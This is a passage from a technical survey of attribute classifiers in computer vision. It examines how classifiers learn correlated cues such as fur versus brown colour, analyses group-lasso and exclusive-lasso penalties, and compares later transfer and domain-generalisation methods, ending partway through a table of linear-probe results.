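Instance-level labels cost more, though they were affordable in 2009. Endres, Farhadi and colleagues (2010) report in *The Benefits and Challenges of Collecting Richer Object Annotations* that labelling the a-Pascal and a-Yahoo objects cost $559.30, with workers spending 42 seconds on a typical task. Accuracy was a bigger concern than cost, because annotators often missed attributes that were too obvious to notice, such as a cat being furry.

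Labeling errors like these matter more to this method than to ordinary training. Suppose all 300 cats in a dataset are furry, but workers forgot to mark 15 of them. Among thousands of objects, 15 wrong labels have little effect. But when the method selects features for cats, those 15 are its only examples of "not furry", so it looks for features that separate them from the cats that were labeled correctly.

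Selecting features within a category also doesn't separate attributes that vary together inside it. Jayaraman and colleagues give the example that cars with wheels are always metallic. If all cars are metallic, metal is constant and the selection discards it. But if cars without visible wheels also show less metal, the classifier can still confuse metal with wheels. This is quite possible, because a car "without wheels" is usually one whose wheels are hidden or outside the frame. A photograph taken through an open door may show seats and very little metal, while a side view shows wheels, metal, doors and mirrors together. The selection could then keep features of metal, doors and mirrors along with those of wheels.

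Small samples add chance correlations, as Jayaraman and colleagues also pointed out. The smallest a-Pascal categories have about 150 objects, and Farhadi and colleagues trained on only part of the collection, which leaves perhaps 75. With 75 objects and 9,751 features, about 90 features unrelated to wheels would by chance have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, with the wheel label. With 500 objects, there would almost certainly be none. Because step 2 keeps any feature selected for at least one category, features that correlate by chance in the small categories end up in the final classifier.

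The 2009 experiments compare selected features with all features, but not with an equally short list chosen from all categories at once, so some of the improvement may have come from using fewer features. Jayaraman and colleagues reran the method in 2014 on 25 of the attributes. Selection within categories, selection across all images and no selection scored within 0.002 of one another on unseen categories. This suggests that the earlier gains depend on the features used, but it does not refute them, because the 2014 study first compressed the features to 105 numbers, which left much less to remove.

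Endres and colleagues concluded that it is hard to avoid correlated features if the labels don't indicate where a property is. They started collecting outlines of parts. In the same year, Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem trained detectors on the marked parts (*Attribute-Centric Recognition for Cross-category Generalization*). Their system found the wheels on a carriage, although its training data included no carriages. Training on marked parts addresses the original example more directly than feature selection does, but only for attributes whose location can be marked.

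### Testing a concept on tasks it was not trained for

Farhadi and colleagues suspected that the problem went well beyond attributes. Programs that detect pedestrians were scoring well at the time, but it was hard to tell whether they had become excellent at finding people or the pedestrian datasets were special. A detector trained on INRIA, a standard pedestrian dataset, that also worked on the PASCAL photographs behind a-Pascal would have been good evidence that it detected people, but they knew of no such detector.

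They proposed testing a classifier on tasks it wasn't trained for but could do if it had learned the concept well. They had used two such tasks: predicting attributes on new kinds of objects from another dataset, and locating an attribute after training only on yes-or-no labels. They expected there were many more.

The proposal is still relevant. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained to find concepts in a neural network's internal activations often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

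Using more than one such task matters because a classifier can pass one of them for the wrong reason. The "eats plankton" classifier scored 0.991 on animals that were not in its training data, so it would have passed a test on new categories. A test of whether it could locate the plankton in the photograph would have shown that it relied on other cues.

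## Feature competition between unrelated attributes

Class-level labels never vary within a category, so they can't be used to select features within each category. Jayaraman and colleagues wanted a remedy that didn't require labels that vary this way, and based it on the meanings of the attributes. "Brown" and "red" are both colours, so their classifiers should probably use the same image features. "Brown" and "furry" are different kinds of property, so their classifiers should use different features, even if most of the brown animals in the training images are also furry. They call this second idea *feature competition*, and hoped it would lead to *decorrelation*, meaning that the "furry" classifier would stop responding to brown.

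Their classifiers detected attributes better on unseen categories. However, the formula they minimised only encourages related attributes to share features. Nothing in it discourages unrelated attributes from sharing them.

### Attribute groups and separable features

Besides labelled images, the method needs a list of attribute groups, with each attribute in exactly one group. The bird dataset comes with 28 groups, such as belly colour and beak shape. For Animals with Attributes, the researchers used nine existing groups, including colour, texture, body parts and habitat. The a-Pascal dataset has no official groups, so they sorted 25 of its 64 attributes into shapes, materials and facial parts, and called the reduced dataset aPY-25.

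The features have to keep different kinds of information apart, because if a single number mixed colour with texture, no classifier could use one without the other. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore counted colours, textures and other patterns separately, in several windows of each image where possible. They then compressed each set of counts on its own with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many numbers in a few. This left 105 numbers for an a-Pascal object, 290 for an animal photograph and 375 for a bird.

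For the birds, the windows are placed on the 15 body parts that people had marked. The classifiers are therefore given the wing's location in every image, including the test images, and only have to learn that "brown wing" depends on that location.

### Three penalties

Let $w_{dm}$ be the weight of feature $d$ in the classifier for attribute $m$, and let $L_m$ be that classifier's logistic loss, which adds up its errors over all training images. Jayaraman and colleagues compare three objectives that add different penalties to the same losses. The *lasso* applies the L1 penalty from the previous section to every attribute:

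$$\sum_m L_m + \lambda \sum_d \sum_m |w_{dm}|$$

The *all-sharing* objective combines the weights that all attributes put on a feature into one Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sum_m L_m + \lambda \sum_d \sqrt{\sum_m w_{dm}^2}$$

This penalty increases less when a classifier uses a feature that another classifier already uses. If one classifier gives a feature a weight of 1, the penalty is 1, but if two classifiers do, it is 1.41 instead of 2.

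The proposed objective restricts the discount to attributes in the same group. If $S_l$ is the set of attributes in group $l$, it is

$$\sum_m L_m + \lambda \sum_d \sum_l \sqrt{\sum_{m \in S_l} w_{dm}^2}$$

This *group penalty* becomes the all-sharing penalty when all attributes are in one group, and the lasso when each attribute has its own group.

An example has three attributes, "brown" and "red" from the colour group and "furry" from the texture group, and two features, one measuring colour and the other texture. Each classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single feature.

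| Weights on the colour feature | Weights on the texture feature | Lasso | All-sharing | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown, red | furry | 3 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| red | brown, furry | 3 | 2.41 | 3 |
| brown, red, furry | none | 3 | 1.73 | 2.41 |

In the first row, the group penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 1.41$ for brown and red together and 1 for furry. Moving brown to the texture feature raises the total from 2.41 to 3, because brown no longer shares a feature with red, and sharing one with furry doesn't reduce the penalty. The group penalty therefore keeps brown with the other colours.

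The third row shows the error that the method should prevent, a "furry" classifier that relies on colour. The group penalty is the same for this error as for the correct arrangement, while the all-sharing penalty is lower for the error (1.73) than for the correct arrangement (2.41). The group penalty therefore removes the incentive that all-sharing gives to mix up unrelated attributes, but it does not penalise mixing them up.

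This changes if "striped" also puts a weight of 1 on the texture feature. The correct arrangement then has a penalty of 2.83. Moving "furry" alone to the colour feature raises the penalty to 3.41, because both attributes lose the reduction they got from sharing texture. Moving both to colour brings it back to 2.83, so the pair stays on texture only because predicting "striped" requires it.

### Why the groups do not compete

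Attributes compete for a feature only if the penalty on one attribute's weight depends on how the other attributes use that feature. The lasso penalises each weight by its own size, whatever the other attributes use, so it creates no such competition. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that even the lasso does, because its penalty can be added up by feature as well as by attribute, but the order of addition doesn't change the sum. Kim and Xing (2009) point out in *Tree-guided group lasso for multi-response regression with structured sparsity* that a lasso over many outputs is equivalent to selecting features for each output separately. The 2014 method follows the optimisation scheme in this genetics paper.

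The same reasoning applies to the group penalty. Each loss $L_m$ involves the weights of one attribute, and each norm involves the weights of one group. Collecting the terms by group gives

$$\sum_l \left[\ \sum_{m \in S_l} L_m + \lambda \sum_d \sqrt{\sum_{m \in S_l} w_{dm}^2}\ \right]$$

Each bracket contains only its own group's weights, so minimising each bracket separately minimises the total. Deleting every texture attribute and retraining with the same $\lambda$ would leave the best colour classifiers unchanged.

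The formula does not support Jayaraman and colleagues' claim that their method pushes "brown" and "furry" to select distinct features even if the two always occur together in training. If each attribute were the only member of its group, identical labels would make the formula's two brackets identical, so the same weights would be best for both attributes.

In their supplement, Jayaraman and colleagues square the penalty to make it easier to minimise, but this does not add the missing competition, because they square the grand total over all features and groups. Squaring 2.41 gives 5.83 for both the first and the third row of the table, so the two arrangements still have equal penalties. Squaring does link the groups, since larger weights in one group increase the penalty for further weight in every group, but the increase is by the same factor for all features, whichever features the first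 group uses. Jayaraman and colleagues also note that squaring preserves the path of solutions, meaning that the same classifiers result at some other value of $\lambda$. *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, a later book chapter by Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues, repeats the original formula with the same explanation.

An attribute in two groups would connect the groups' bracketed terms. Kim and Xing's method uses such overlapping groups, but the overlap only extends the reduced penalty to more outputs. The 2014 experiments had no overlapping groups.

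### How sharing can still separate fur from brown

Any decorrelation must come from sharing within groups and from sparsity, the tendency of these penalties to set many weights to exactly zero. Sharing can help because when one attribute in a group already gives a feature a large weight, the others can use that feature with little added penalty. If "striped" has a weight of 1 on a texture feature, giving "furry" a weight of 0.1 on it adds only 0.005 to the penalty. The same weight on a colour feature that no texture attribute uses adds 0.1, twenty times as much. So if the other texture attributes rely on texture features, the "furry" classifier will tend to use them too.

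Jayaraman and colleagues give a similar example with "hooked beak" and "brown belly", which might often occur together. "Yellow belly" is easier to learn, and it draws the "brown belly" classifier towards features that work for both belly colours. They say this indirectly leads the "hooked beak" classifier to different features. According to the formula, however, nothing in the belly group affects "hooked beak", and only other beak shapes can draw it to the beak.

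The benefit therefore depends on which attributes are grouped together. *Multi-task CNN Model for Attribute Prediction* (Abdulnabi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) lists the texture group for the animals as patches, spots, stripes, furry, hairless and tough-skinned. "Hairless" is close to the opposite of "furry". If brown indicates fur in the training images, then the absence of brown indicates hairlessness, and colour is useful to both classifiers. The penalty ignores the sign of a weight, so it is lower when they share this wrong feature. Stripes and spots are more helpful to group with "furry", provided that they aren't tied to colour in the same way.

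Some attribute groups have no suitable features to share. The animal vocabulary includes 24 attributes in the nutrition, character and behaviour groups, and sharing features between "timid" and "smart" doesn't help if neither property is visible in a photograph.

### Penalties that do link attributes

Zhou, Jin and Hoi (2010), in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection*, had already proposed a penalty with real competition, for sorting documents into categories. For each feature, the *exclusive lasso* adds up the sizes of the weights from all tasks and squares the sum before moving on to the next feature:

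$$\sum_d \left(\sum_m |w_{dm}|\right)^2$$

Because of the squaring, a weight adds more to the penalty when other tasks use the same feature. In the table's first row, the colour feature contributes $2^2$ and the texture feature $1^2$, for a total of 5. With all three attributes on the colour feature, the total is $3^2 = 9$. But the exclusive lasso penalty does not depend on what the attributes mean, so it discourages brown and red from sharing a feature just as strongly as it discourages brown and furry.

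Combining the two ideas would have produced the effect that Jayaraman and colleagues describe. One way to do this is to sum the group norms for each feature and square the result. The penalty would then be 3 for the first row, 5 for the second and 5.83 for the third, so the correct arrangement would have the lowest penalty.

Two of the three 2014 authors had used a penalty of this linking kind before. In 2011, Hwang, Grauman and Sha, in *Learning a Tree of Metrics with Disjoint Visual Features*, wanted a system to use different features for telling cats from dogs than for telling Persian cats from Siamese cats. For each pair of such problems, they added the two lists of non-negative feature weights, $v$ and $v'$, and penalised the squared length of the sum:

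$$\lVert v + v' \rVert^2 = \lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert v' \rVert^2 + 2\,v^{T}v'$$

The last term, which the 2014 formula lacks, grows whenever both problems use the same feature. On artificial data where the broad and fine distinctions depended on different features, this penalty raised accuracy by 4.05%, compared with 0.90% for sparsity alone.

Jayaraman and colleagues cite both earlier methods but say that those methods exploit the mutual exclusivity of object labels. An animal cannot be both a cat and a dog, but attributes such as brown and furry can occur together.

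Competition alone would not solve the problem of the bears either. Suppose "brown" and "furry" have identical labels, and colour and texture predict them equally well. The exclusive lasso penalty is 2 whether brown uses colour and furry uses texture or the other way round. It is also 2 if each classifier puts a weight of one half on both features, which makes the two classifiers identical. Something else has to connect the word "furry" to texture, and in the 2014 method only the other attributes in its group can do that.

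Exclusive penalties are still used. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) applies one to sparse autoencoders, networks that represent another model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. This penalty encourages each feature to be active mainly within one group of image regions, and a second penalty encourages regions in the same group to activate the same features.

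### The hard-seen test

Jayaraman and colleagues trained on 60% of the images from seen categories and tested on three sets. The *unseen* set contains new categories, and the *all-seen* set contains other images from the training categories. The *hard-seen* set contains the all-seen images whose labels are unusual for their category, such as an albino elephant for "grey" or a cat with hidden ears for "has ears".

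The hard-seen set directly tests whether a classifier relies on the category as a correlated cue. A classifier that recognises the animal perfectly and then reports its usual attribute would be wrong on every hard-seen image. The test needs instance-level labels, so the researchers could not use it on Animals with Attributes.

The hard-seen set also collects labelling errors. The 15 cats that workers forgot to mark as furry in the earlier example would end up in the hard-seen set for "furry", and a perfect fur detector would be marked wrong on them. Since the bird labels are noisy, some of the hard-seen birds are probably ordinary birds with careless labels.

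Hard-seen images can also help choose $\lambda$, which all the methods need. In their main experiments, Jayaraman and colleagues chose it with held-out images from unseen categories. This treats the methods equally, but someone training a classifier for unknown future categories has no such images. In the supplement, they instead used 200 bird images from seen species. For their own method, choosing $\lambda$ on hard-seen images gave an average precision of 0.224 on unseen birds, close to the best possible value, while choosing it on all-seen images gave 0.215. For the competing methods, hard-seen images often led to a poor choice. The supplement reports the same success for all three datasets, which is puzzling because, according to the paper, the animals have no hard-seen set.

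### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar objects

The table gives average precision across all attributes. "Standard" means a separate logistic classifier for each attribute with a penalty on squared weights, and "within-category" means the 2009 selection method. Average precision depends on how common an attribute is, so scores are comparable along a row but not down a column.

| Test set | Standard | Lasso | All-sharing | Within-category | Group penalty |
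|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, unseen | 0.184 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.191 | 0.211 |
| Birds, hard-seen | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.276 | 0.296 |
| Birds, all-seen | 0.237 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.265 |
| Animals, unseen | 0.537 | 0.527 | 0.538 | not applicable | 0.550 |
| Animals, all-seen | 0.669 | 0.618 | 0.602 | not applicable | 0.648 |
| aPY-25, unseen | 0.273 | 0.271 | 0.260 | 0.273 | 0.299 |
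| aPY-25, hard-seen | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.278 | 0.332 |
| aPY-25, all-seen | 0.377 | 0.318 | 0.256 | 0.360 | 0.302 |

The group penalty scores highest on every unseen and hard-seen set. When Jayaraman and colleagues compared the 422 attributes individually on unseen categories, the penalty beat standard training on nearly all of them.

The results on aPY-25 are the best evidence for decorrelation. The group penalty raised average precision by 0.026 on unseen categories and by 0.047 on hard-seen images, but lowered it by 0.075 on the all-seen set. A classifier that stopped using correlated cues would produce this pattern, because the cues still work on ordinary images of familiar categories. The all-seen loss is a fifth of the standard classifier's score and nearly three times the gain on unseen categories, though Jayaraman and colleagues call such losses mild. The results on animals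 were similar but smaller, with a gain of 0.013 on unseen animals and a loss of 0.021 on seen ones.

The birds do not fit this pattern, because the gains over standard training are nearly the same on unseen species (0.028), hard-seen images (0.026) and the all-seen set (0.029). If the improvement came mainly from dropping correlated cues, it should be smaller or negative where those cues still work. A simpler explanation is that rare attributes had too few examples, and sharing features with related attributes improved their classifiers on all three sets. Birds supply 312 of the 422 attributes, so they also dominate the count of improved attributes.

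The group penalty differs from the lasso only in its discount for sharing within a group of attributes with related meanings. The lasso did slightly worse than standard training on all three unseen sets, so sparsity alone does not explain the improvement there. Sharing among all attributes did not help much either, with a gain of 0.001 on unseen animals and losses on unseen birds and aPY-25. The benefit came from sharing among attributes with related meanings.

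### Naming and sorting unseen categories

Jayaraman and colleagues then used the classifiers for direct attribute prediction. The group penalty raised accuracy from 26.3% to 30.6% on the ten unseen animals and from 9.7% to 10.7% on 100 unseen bird species, where chance accuracy is 1%. On the twelve unseen categories of aPY-25, accuracy fell slightly, from 20.1% to 19.4%, even though the attribute scores had improved. Jayaraman and colleagues suspect that direct attribute prediction is less reliable with only 25 attributes.

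The gain of 4.3 percentage points on the animals is large for an increase of 0.013 in average precision. This may be because direct attribute prediction counts a cue several times when several classifiers rely on it. Classifiers that rely on different cues would then name animals better even if each were only slightly more accurate. With ten test animals, a change in how the system handles one or two could also account for much of the gain. Both results are well below the 40.5% that Lampert and colleagues reported in 2009 on ten unseen animals, perhaps partly because each image was compressed to 290 numbers.

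In another experiment, the system had to discover categories without descriptions. An algorithm clustered images of unseen categories by their predicted attributes, and the researchers scored how well the clusters matched the true categories, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The group penalty raised the score from 0.176 to 0.248 on aPY-25, from 0.224 to 0.241 on the animals, and from 0.372 to 0.428 on families of birds. For the bird families, even clusters based on the true attribute labels scored only 0.494.

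### Which parts of the bird matter

Each bird feature comes from a known body part, so Jayaraman and colleagues could measure how much each part contributed to a prediction. They multiplied each feature by its weight and summed the absolute values for each part. For the bird whose "brown wing" the standard classifier had judged mainly by its head, the new classifier relied almost entirely on the wing. They also show similar improvements for "blue back", "olive back", "crested head" and "spatulate beak".

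The researchers selected these five maps as examples, and because the maps drop the sign, a part also lights up if its features count against the attribute. The change still matches what sharing features within groups would produce. "Brown wing" is grouped with the other wing colours. The training images for the whole group should include more birds whose head and wings differ in colour than the images for brown alone, and the wing features are the ones that work for the whole group.

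In other examples, the new classifiers respond to the visible surface. One photograph shows a bird in muck with black grime stuck to its belly. The new classifier correctly predicted that its underparts were not brown, while the standard classifier predicted that they were.

The new classifiers tended to fail when the image contained little information because it was blurred or the object was very small. In one low-resolution picture of a bird, the standard classifier found the feathers and the new one missed them. Jayaraman and colleagues think recognising other parts of the bird might have helped the standard classifier. A classifier that ignores such correlated cues must rely on the named property even when it is hard to see.

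### The same penalty in trained networks

The groups are independent only if the features are fixed. Abdulnabi and colleagues fine-tuned a separate network for each animal attribute, then built every attribute's classifier from a common set of learned patterns. They applied the group penalty to the weights with which each classifier mixes these patterns. Changing a pattern affects every attribute that uses it, so the groups do influence one another, but this influence isn't a penalty for using the same pattern.

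On Animals with Attributes, the reported average precision is 81.2% for this system, 75.4% for separate networks and 64.8% for the 2014 method. The 64.8% is the 2014 method's result on seen animals, where standard training scored higher, at 66.9%. The comparison therefore shows the advantage of network features and sharing, but it provides little evidence about correlated cues, because these cues help on familiar animals.

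Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, reused the 2014 penalty as an "attribute decorrelation loss" in a network that learns its features and attribute detectors together. The network compares each attribute's detector with every location in the image and uses the best match, which also indicates where it found the attribute. Xu and colleagues could therefore measure how well the network located attributes on the bird dataset, whereas the 2014 paper had illustrated localization with a few pictures.

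Adding the penalty raised the share of correctly located bird parts from 35.2% to 49.0%. For the head, the share rose from 38.8% to 60.2%, but for the back it rose only from 25.2% to 25.9%. Accuracy in naming unseen categories rose much less, by 0.3 percentage points on birds, 1.4 on animals and 0.5 on a dataset of scenes.

The network still confused "white belly" with "white breast" in some images. The two parts are next to each other and often match, whatever the colour. The breast would therefore be just as useful for detecting the other belly colours in the group, so sharing features with them does little to stop the "white belly" detector from relying on it.

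## Failure on unseen categories: a correlated cue or a different appearance?

A classifier can respond to exactly the named property and still fail on a new category, because the property looks different there. Liu and Kovashka (2016) give the example of "patches" in *Adapting Attributes by Selecting Features Similar across Domains*. A classifier that has learned what patches look like on giraffes may well miss the very different patches of pandas and dalmatians. Feature selection within categories and feature competition are both based on the assumption that a classifier fails on a new category because it learned a correlated cue.

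The two causes need different remedies. If the "patches" classifier relies on grassland in the background, it should be trained not to use the background. If it has learned only what giraffe patches look like, ignoring the background won't help. It needs either examples of other kinds of patches or features that all patches share. Chen and colleagues discuss both problems in their book chapter, and for the second they ask whether fluffiness on a dog is the same as fluffiness on a towel.

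Let $u$ be the features that depict the property, $v$ all other features, and $a$ the presence of the attribute. A correlated cue causes failure when $P(v \mid a)$ changes between seen and unseen categories, whereas a different appearance causes failure when $P(u \mid a)$ changes.

### Observations that separate the two causes

A classifier can have low accuracy on a new category either because it learned a correlated cue or because the property looks different in that category. Suppose a "patches" classifier, trained on photographs of hoofed animals in grassland, fails to label pandas as having patches. Four further observations are possible, and three of them would distinguish between these causes.

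| Observation | If it learned grassland | If it learned giraffe patches |
|---|---|---|
| A giraffe indoors | misses the patches | finds the patches |
| A lion, which has no patches, in grassland | reports patches | reports none |
| Retraining on hoofed animals with varied backgrounds | pandas improve | pandas stay poor |
| Adding labelled pandas to the training images | pandas improve | pandas improve |

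The hard-seen images of Jayaraman and colleagues come close to the first test, because they show familiar categories with unusual attributes. The group penalty improves results on these images, and a difference in appearance between seen and unseen categories cannot explain the improvement, since all the categories were seen. The last row matters for much of the later work, because labelled examples from the new category help in both cases. A successful adaptation therefore does not show which problem the classifier had.

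For some attributes, the distinction between a correlated cue and a different appearance is unclear. *Wizmos* (2026) describes a method for adjusting one attribute at a time in AI-generated images. A ripeness control fitted on bananas was less reliable on other fruits, while a control for the height of the horizon worked about equally well across kinds of scene. The ripeness failure could be described either way, because yellow is both how a ripe banana looks and a separate attribute that accompanies ripeness in pictures of bananas. The distinction is easier to draw for fur, because people can point to the hair.

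### From hoofed animals to carnivores

Liu and Kovashka measured transfer between two groups in Animals with Attributes, training on 1,000 images of ten hoofed species and testing on 1,000 images of twenty carnivores. They used the 13 attributes that hold for between a quarter and three quarters of the species in each group. The features were 4,096 activations from a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet.

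These deep features did not make the classifiers transfer. The table gives accuracy for seven of the attributes. The second column shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the share of carnivore species that have the attribute.

| Attribute | Commoner answer | Trained on hoofed animals | Trained on 20 carnivore images | Adapted with the same 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
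| Black | 65% | 52.0% | 65.1% | 65.4% |
| Brown | 70% | 63.0% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| Bulbous | 60% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 66.3% |
| Lives in mountains | 75% | 64.9% | 76.3% | 74.1% |
| Muscular | 55% | 62.1% | 59.4% | 67.0% |
| Smelly | 60% | 38.7% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| White | 50% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 68.0% |

The classifiers trained on hoofed animals did better than always giving the more common answer only for "muscular" and "white". Part of this failure comes from differences in how common the attributes are in each group, rather than from cues or appearance. The table of attributes lists 70% of the hoofed species as smelly but 40% of the carnivores, so a classifier that always answered "smelly" would score 40% on the carnivores, about the same as the trained classifier. The area under the ROC curve would have removed this effect, but Liu and Kovashka report accuracy.

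A different appearance could easily explain the failures on "patches" and "bulbous". It explains "black" less well, because black fur looks much the same on a bull and a panther, but the "black" classifier still scored only 52.0%. Possible reasons are a correlated cue, features that capture colour poorly, and coarse class-level labels. Liu and Kovashka warn that a "furry" classifier might capture the background. Their experiment shows that transfer fails, but it doesn't include observations that would identify the cause.

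Their remedy adapts the old classifier with a few labelled images from the new group. If $f_S(x)$ is the score from the classifier trained on hoofed animals, the new score is

$$f(x) = f_S(x) + w_\Delta^{T}x$$

The program learns only the correction $w_\Delta$, using the earlier support vector machine formula with the penalty on large weights applied to $w_\Delta$. The new classifier therefore stays close to the old one unless a larger correction improves the fit to the carnivore images enough to outweigh the penalty.

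On average, this correction alone did no better than a classifier trained from scratch on the few carnivore images. Liu and Kovashka therefore first discarded most of the features. For each feature $j$, they compared its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ among hoofed animals with the attribute ($S$) and carnivores with the attribute ($T$):

$$s_j = \frac{(\mu_{S,j} - \mu_{T,j})^2}{\sigma_{S,j}^2 + \sigma_{T,j}^2}$$

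Liu and Kovashka did the same for animals without the attribute, averaged the two rankings, and kept the 500 features that differed least between the groups. With 20 carnivore images, the adapted classifiers were the best on average, and they beat training on those images alone for nine of the 13 attributes. The attributes that did worse included "smelly", "forager" and "lives in mountains", which they describe as not visual. With more carnivore images, the advantage disappeared. The gains are also smaller than they look, because only "bulbous", "muscular" and "white" scored well above always guessing the more common answer in the table.

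The selection scores features only by their similarity across the two groups. It therefore discards a feature for grassland if patched carnivores live elsewhere, and it also discards a feature for giraffe patches. This addresses both causes without distinguishing them. The selection also keeps features that are equally uninformative in both groups.

### A separate classifier for each category

In 2014, Chao-Yeh Chen and Kristen Grauman addressed the second cause, different appearance, with a method that Chen and colleagues describe in the book chapter. Instead of one "furry" classifier for all categories, they wanted one for dogs, another for towels and so on. Classifiers trained only on their own category did worse than a single shared one, because most combinations of category and attribute have too few images. So they trained the "furry dog" classifier on all categories, but penalised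 errors on dogs more heavily than other errors.

Even so, only 16% of the possible combinations in their ImageNet data had the labelled examples that this requires. They filled in the rest with *analogous attributes*, classifiers inferred from other classifiers. If a system has learned spotted dogs, brown dogs and striped zebras, it can estimate what a classifier for striped dogs should look like. The method arranges all the trained weights in a three-dimensional table and approximates each entry by a sum over a small number of hidden factors:

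$$w_{cmd} \approx \sum_k O_{kc}\,A_{km}\,F_{kd}$$

Here $w_{cmd}$ is the weight of feature $d$ in the classifier for attribute $m$ on category $c$. The numbers $O_{kc}$, $A_{km}$ and $F_{kd}$ describe how strongly factor $k$ applies to that category, attribute and feature, respectively. Fitting these numbers to the known weights also gives values for the missing weights.

On 384 ImageNet categories and 25 attributes, the shared classifiers had a mean average precision of 0.714, and the category-specific ones had 0.730. Inferred classifiers scored 0.726, although they used no labelled images of the combination of category and attribute being tested. The results on 280 kinds of scene were similar, with 0.634 for shared classifiers and 0.643 for inferred ones.

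The individual cases fit the idea that differences in appearance matter. The inferred classifiers helped most where an attribute looks unusual on an object, such as the spots of a killer whale, and could hurt performance where it looks the same everywhere, as with "black". But the average gain is small, and part of it may come from relying less on correlated cues. Cues that all dogs share are less useful to a classifier that concentrates on dogs, much as in the feature selection of Farhadi and colleagues. In one example, Chen and colleagues suspect that the smooth background, a correlated cue, led the shared classifier to wrongly label a Ferris wheel "smooth".

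The method also needs some trained attribute classifiers for a category before the table can supply the others, so it does not apply to an entirely new category.

Nagarajan and Grauman (2018), in *Attributes as Operators*, went further and treated an attribute as a change to an object, with no appearance of its own. An object such as "banana" is a list of 300 numbers $o$, an attribute such as "sliced" is a matrix $M_a$, and the product $M_a o$ represents a sliced banana. "Old" can therefore change a church in one way and a shoe in another. The system names an image by finding the nearest product. The test images show new combinations of familiar attributes and objects. With all combinations as candidates, the system named 11.4% of images correctly on a dataset of everyday objects, against 5.7% for the next best method, and 23.4% against 9.4% on shoes. When only the new combinations were candidates,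 simpler systems did better. Analogous attributes scored just 0.2% on the everyday objects, where only 4% of the table's entries were known.

### Features that vary little between categories

Gan and colleagues wanted attribute classifiers that work on categories with no labelled images. They borrowed from *domain generalisation*, which trains a system on several sources of data, or domains, so that it works on a source it has never seen. They treated each category as a domain and looked for new features whose distribution is nearly the same in every category, assuming that a classifier using these features would also work on an unseen category.

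Let $K$ be a matrix with the similarity of every pair among $N$ training images, and let $B$ be the transformation to learn, so that the rows of $KB$ are the images' new features. The objective is

$$\max_B\ \frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(\gamma\,B^{T}K^{2}B/N + (1-\gamma)\,B^{T}KLKB\right)}{\operatorname{tr}\left(B^{T}KQKB + B^{T}KB\right)}$$

The first term in the numerator measures how much the new features vary across all images, which stops them from collapsing to a constant. The second uses $L$, a matrix of how many attributes each pair of images shares, to reward similar features for images with similar attributes. The important term is the first in the denominator, which uses $Q$, an encoding of the categories, to measure how far apart the categories' averages are. The last term keeps the transformation simple, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms in the numerator.

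Gan and colleagues compared the result with the separate classifiers of direct attribute prediction, with the same network features as input for both. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on unseen categories, in percent. "Matching only" leaves out the term with $L$, so it learns the new features without attribute labels.

| Dataset | Direct | Indirect | Matching only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
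| Animals | 78.9 | 79.2 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| Birds | 72.1 | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| a-Yahoo | 77.4 | not given | 82.3 | 84.7 |

The full method improved detection of 71 of the 85 animal attributes and 272 of the 312 bird attributes. It also raised accuracy in naming unseen animals from 58.9% to 73.8%. Indirect attribute prediction, which has no attribute classifiers, detected attributes at least as well as the direct method on both animals and birds.

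It is less clear which cause the method removes. The method suppresses features that identify a category, so it should reduce the use of the category as a cue, but it does not suppress a cue that varies to the same extent within every category. It also addresses the second cause, the difference in appearance, because it suppresses features specific to giraffe patches or panda patches and keeps what the two have in common.

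The method can suppress the named property as well. Suppose half of the training categories are furry, and a feature is 1 on every furry animal and 0 on every other. This perfect fur detector has a variance of 0.25, all of it between categories, so the matching term penalises it in full. A feature for bright lighting that is 1 on half of the images in each category has the same variance, but none of it is between categories, so it gets no such penalty. Gan and colleagues, who match the distribution of the features alone, acknowledge part of the problem when they say that ideally they would match the joint distribution of features and attributes.

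In the full method, the attribute labels in $L$ can counteract this penalty. But matching alone produced most of the improvement, so isolating the named property probably doesn't explain all of it. Some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure, which is nonlinear, while the direct classifiers were linear. The comparison doesn't include the nonlinear measure without the matching.

Gan and colleagues found large gains for attributes such as "muscle" and "domestic", which occur in animals that look quite different, and hardly any for "swim", which similar-looking animals share. Domestication itself isn't visible in a photograph, though a collar or a farmyard can be, so a better "domestic" classifier may have found a more widespread cue. The gain for "domestic" therefore may not mean that earlier classifiers failed because the attribute looked different in unseen categories. The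 correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" predictions on a-Yahoo, which Farhadi and colleagues had used in 2009, would have tested more directly whether classifiers fail because they learn a correlated cue.

### Holding out whole supercategories

*Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter test to much better features. The study used 1,854 object concepts, such as cat, strawberry and chair, and 211 attributes. For each attribute, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a linear classifier that takes an already trained network's output as its features. They tested whether a probe that learns "has four legs" from animals also works on chairs.

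The networks were CLIP and SigLIP, which learned to match images with text from the web, and Swin-V2 and DINOv3, which learned from images alone. Fircă and colleagues divided the concepts into training and test sets in several ways. A random division put closely related concepts, such as cup and mug, in different sets. A stricter division grouped the concepts into 100 clusters by image similarity and kept each cluster in one set. The strictest division kept each of 53 supercategories, such as containers, in one set.

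They scored the probes by *F1 selectivity*, which is a probe's F1 minus the F1 that guessing would achieve. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and the share of actual positives that it finds.

| Network | Random | Clusters | Supercategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 |
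| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 |

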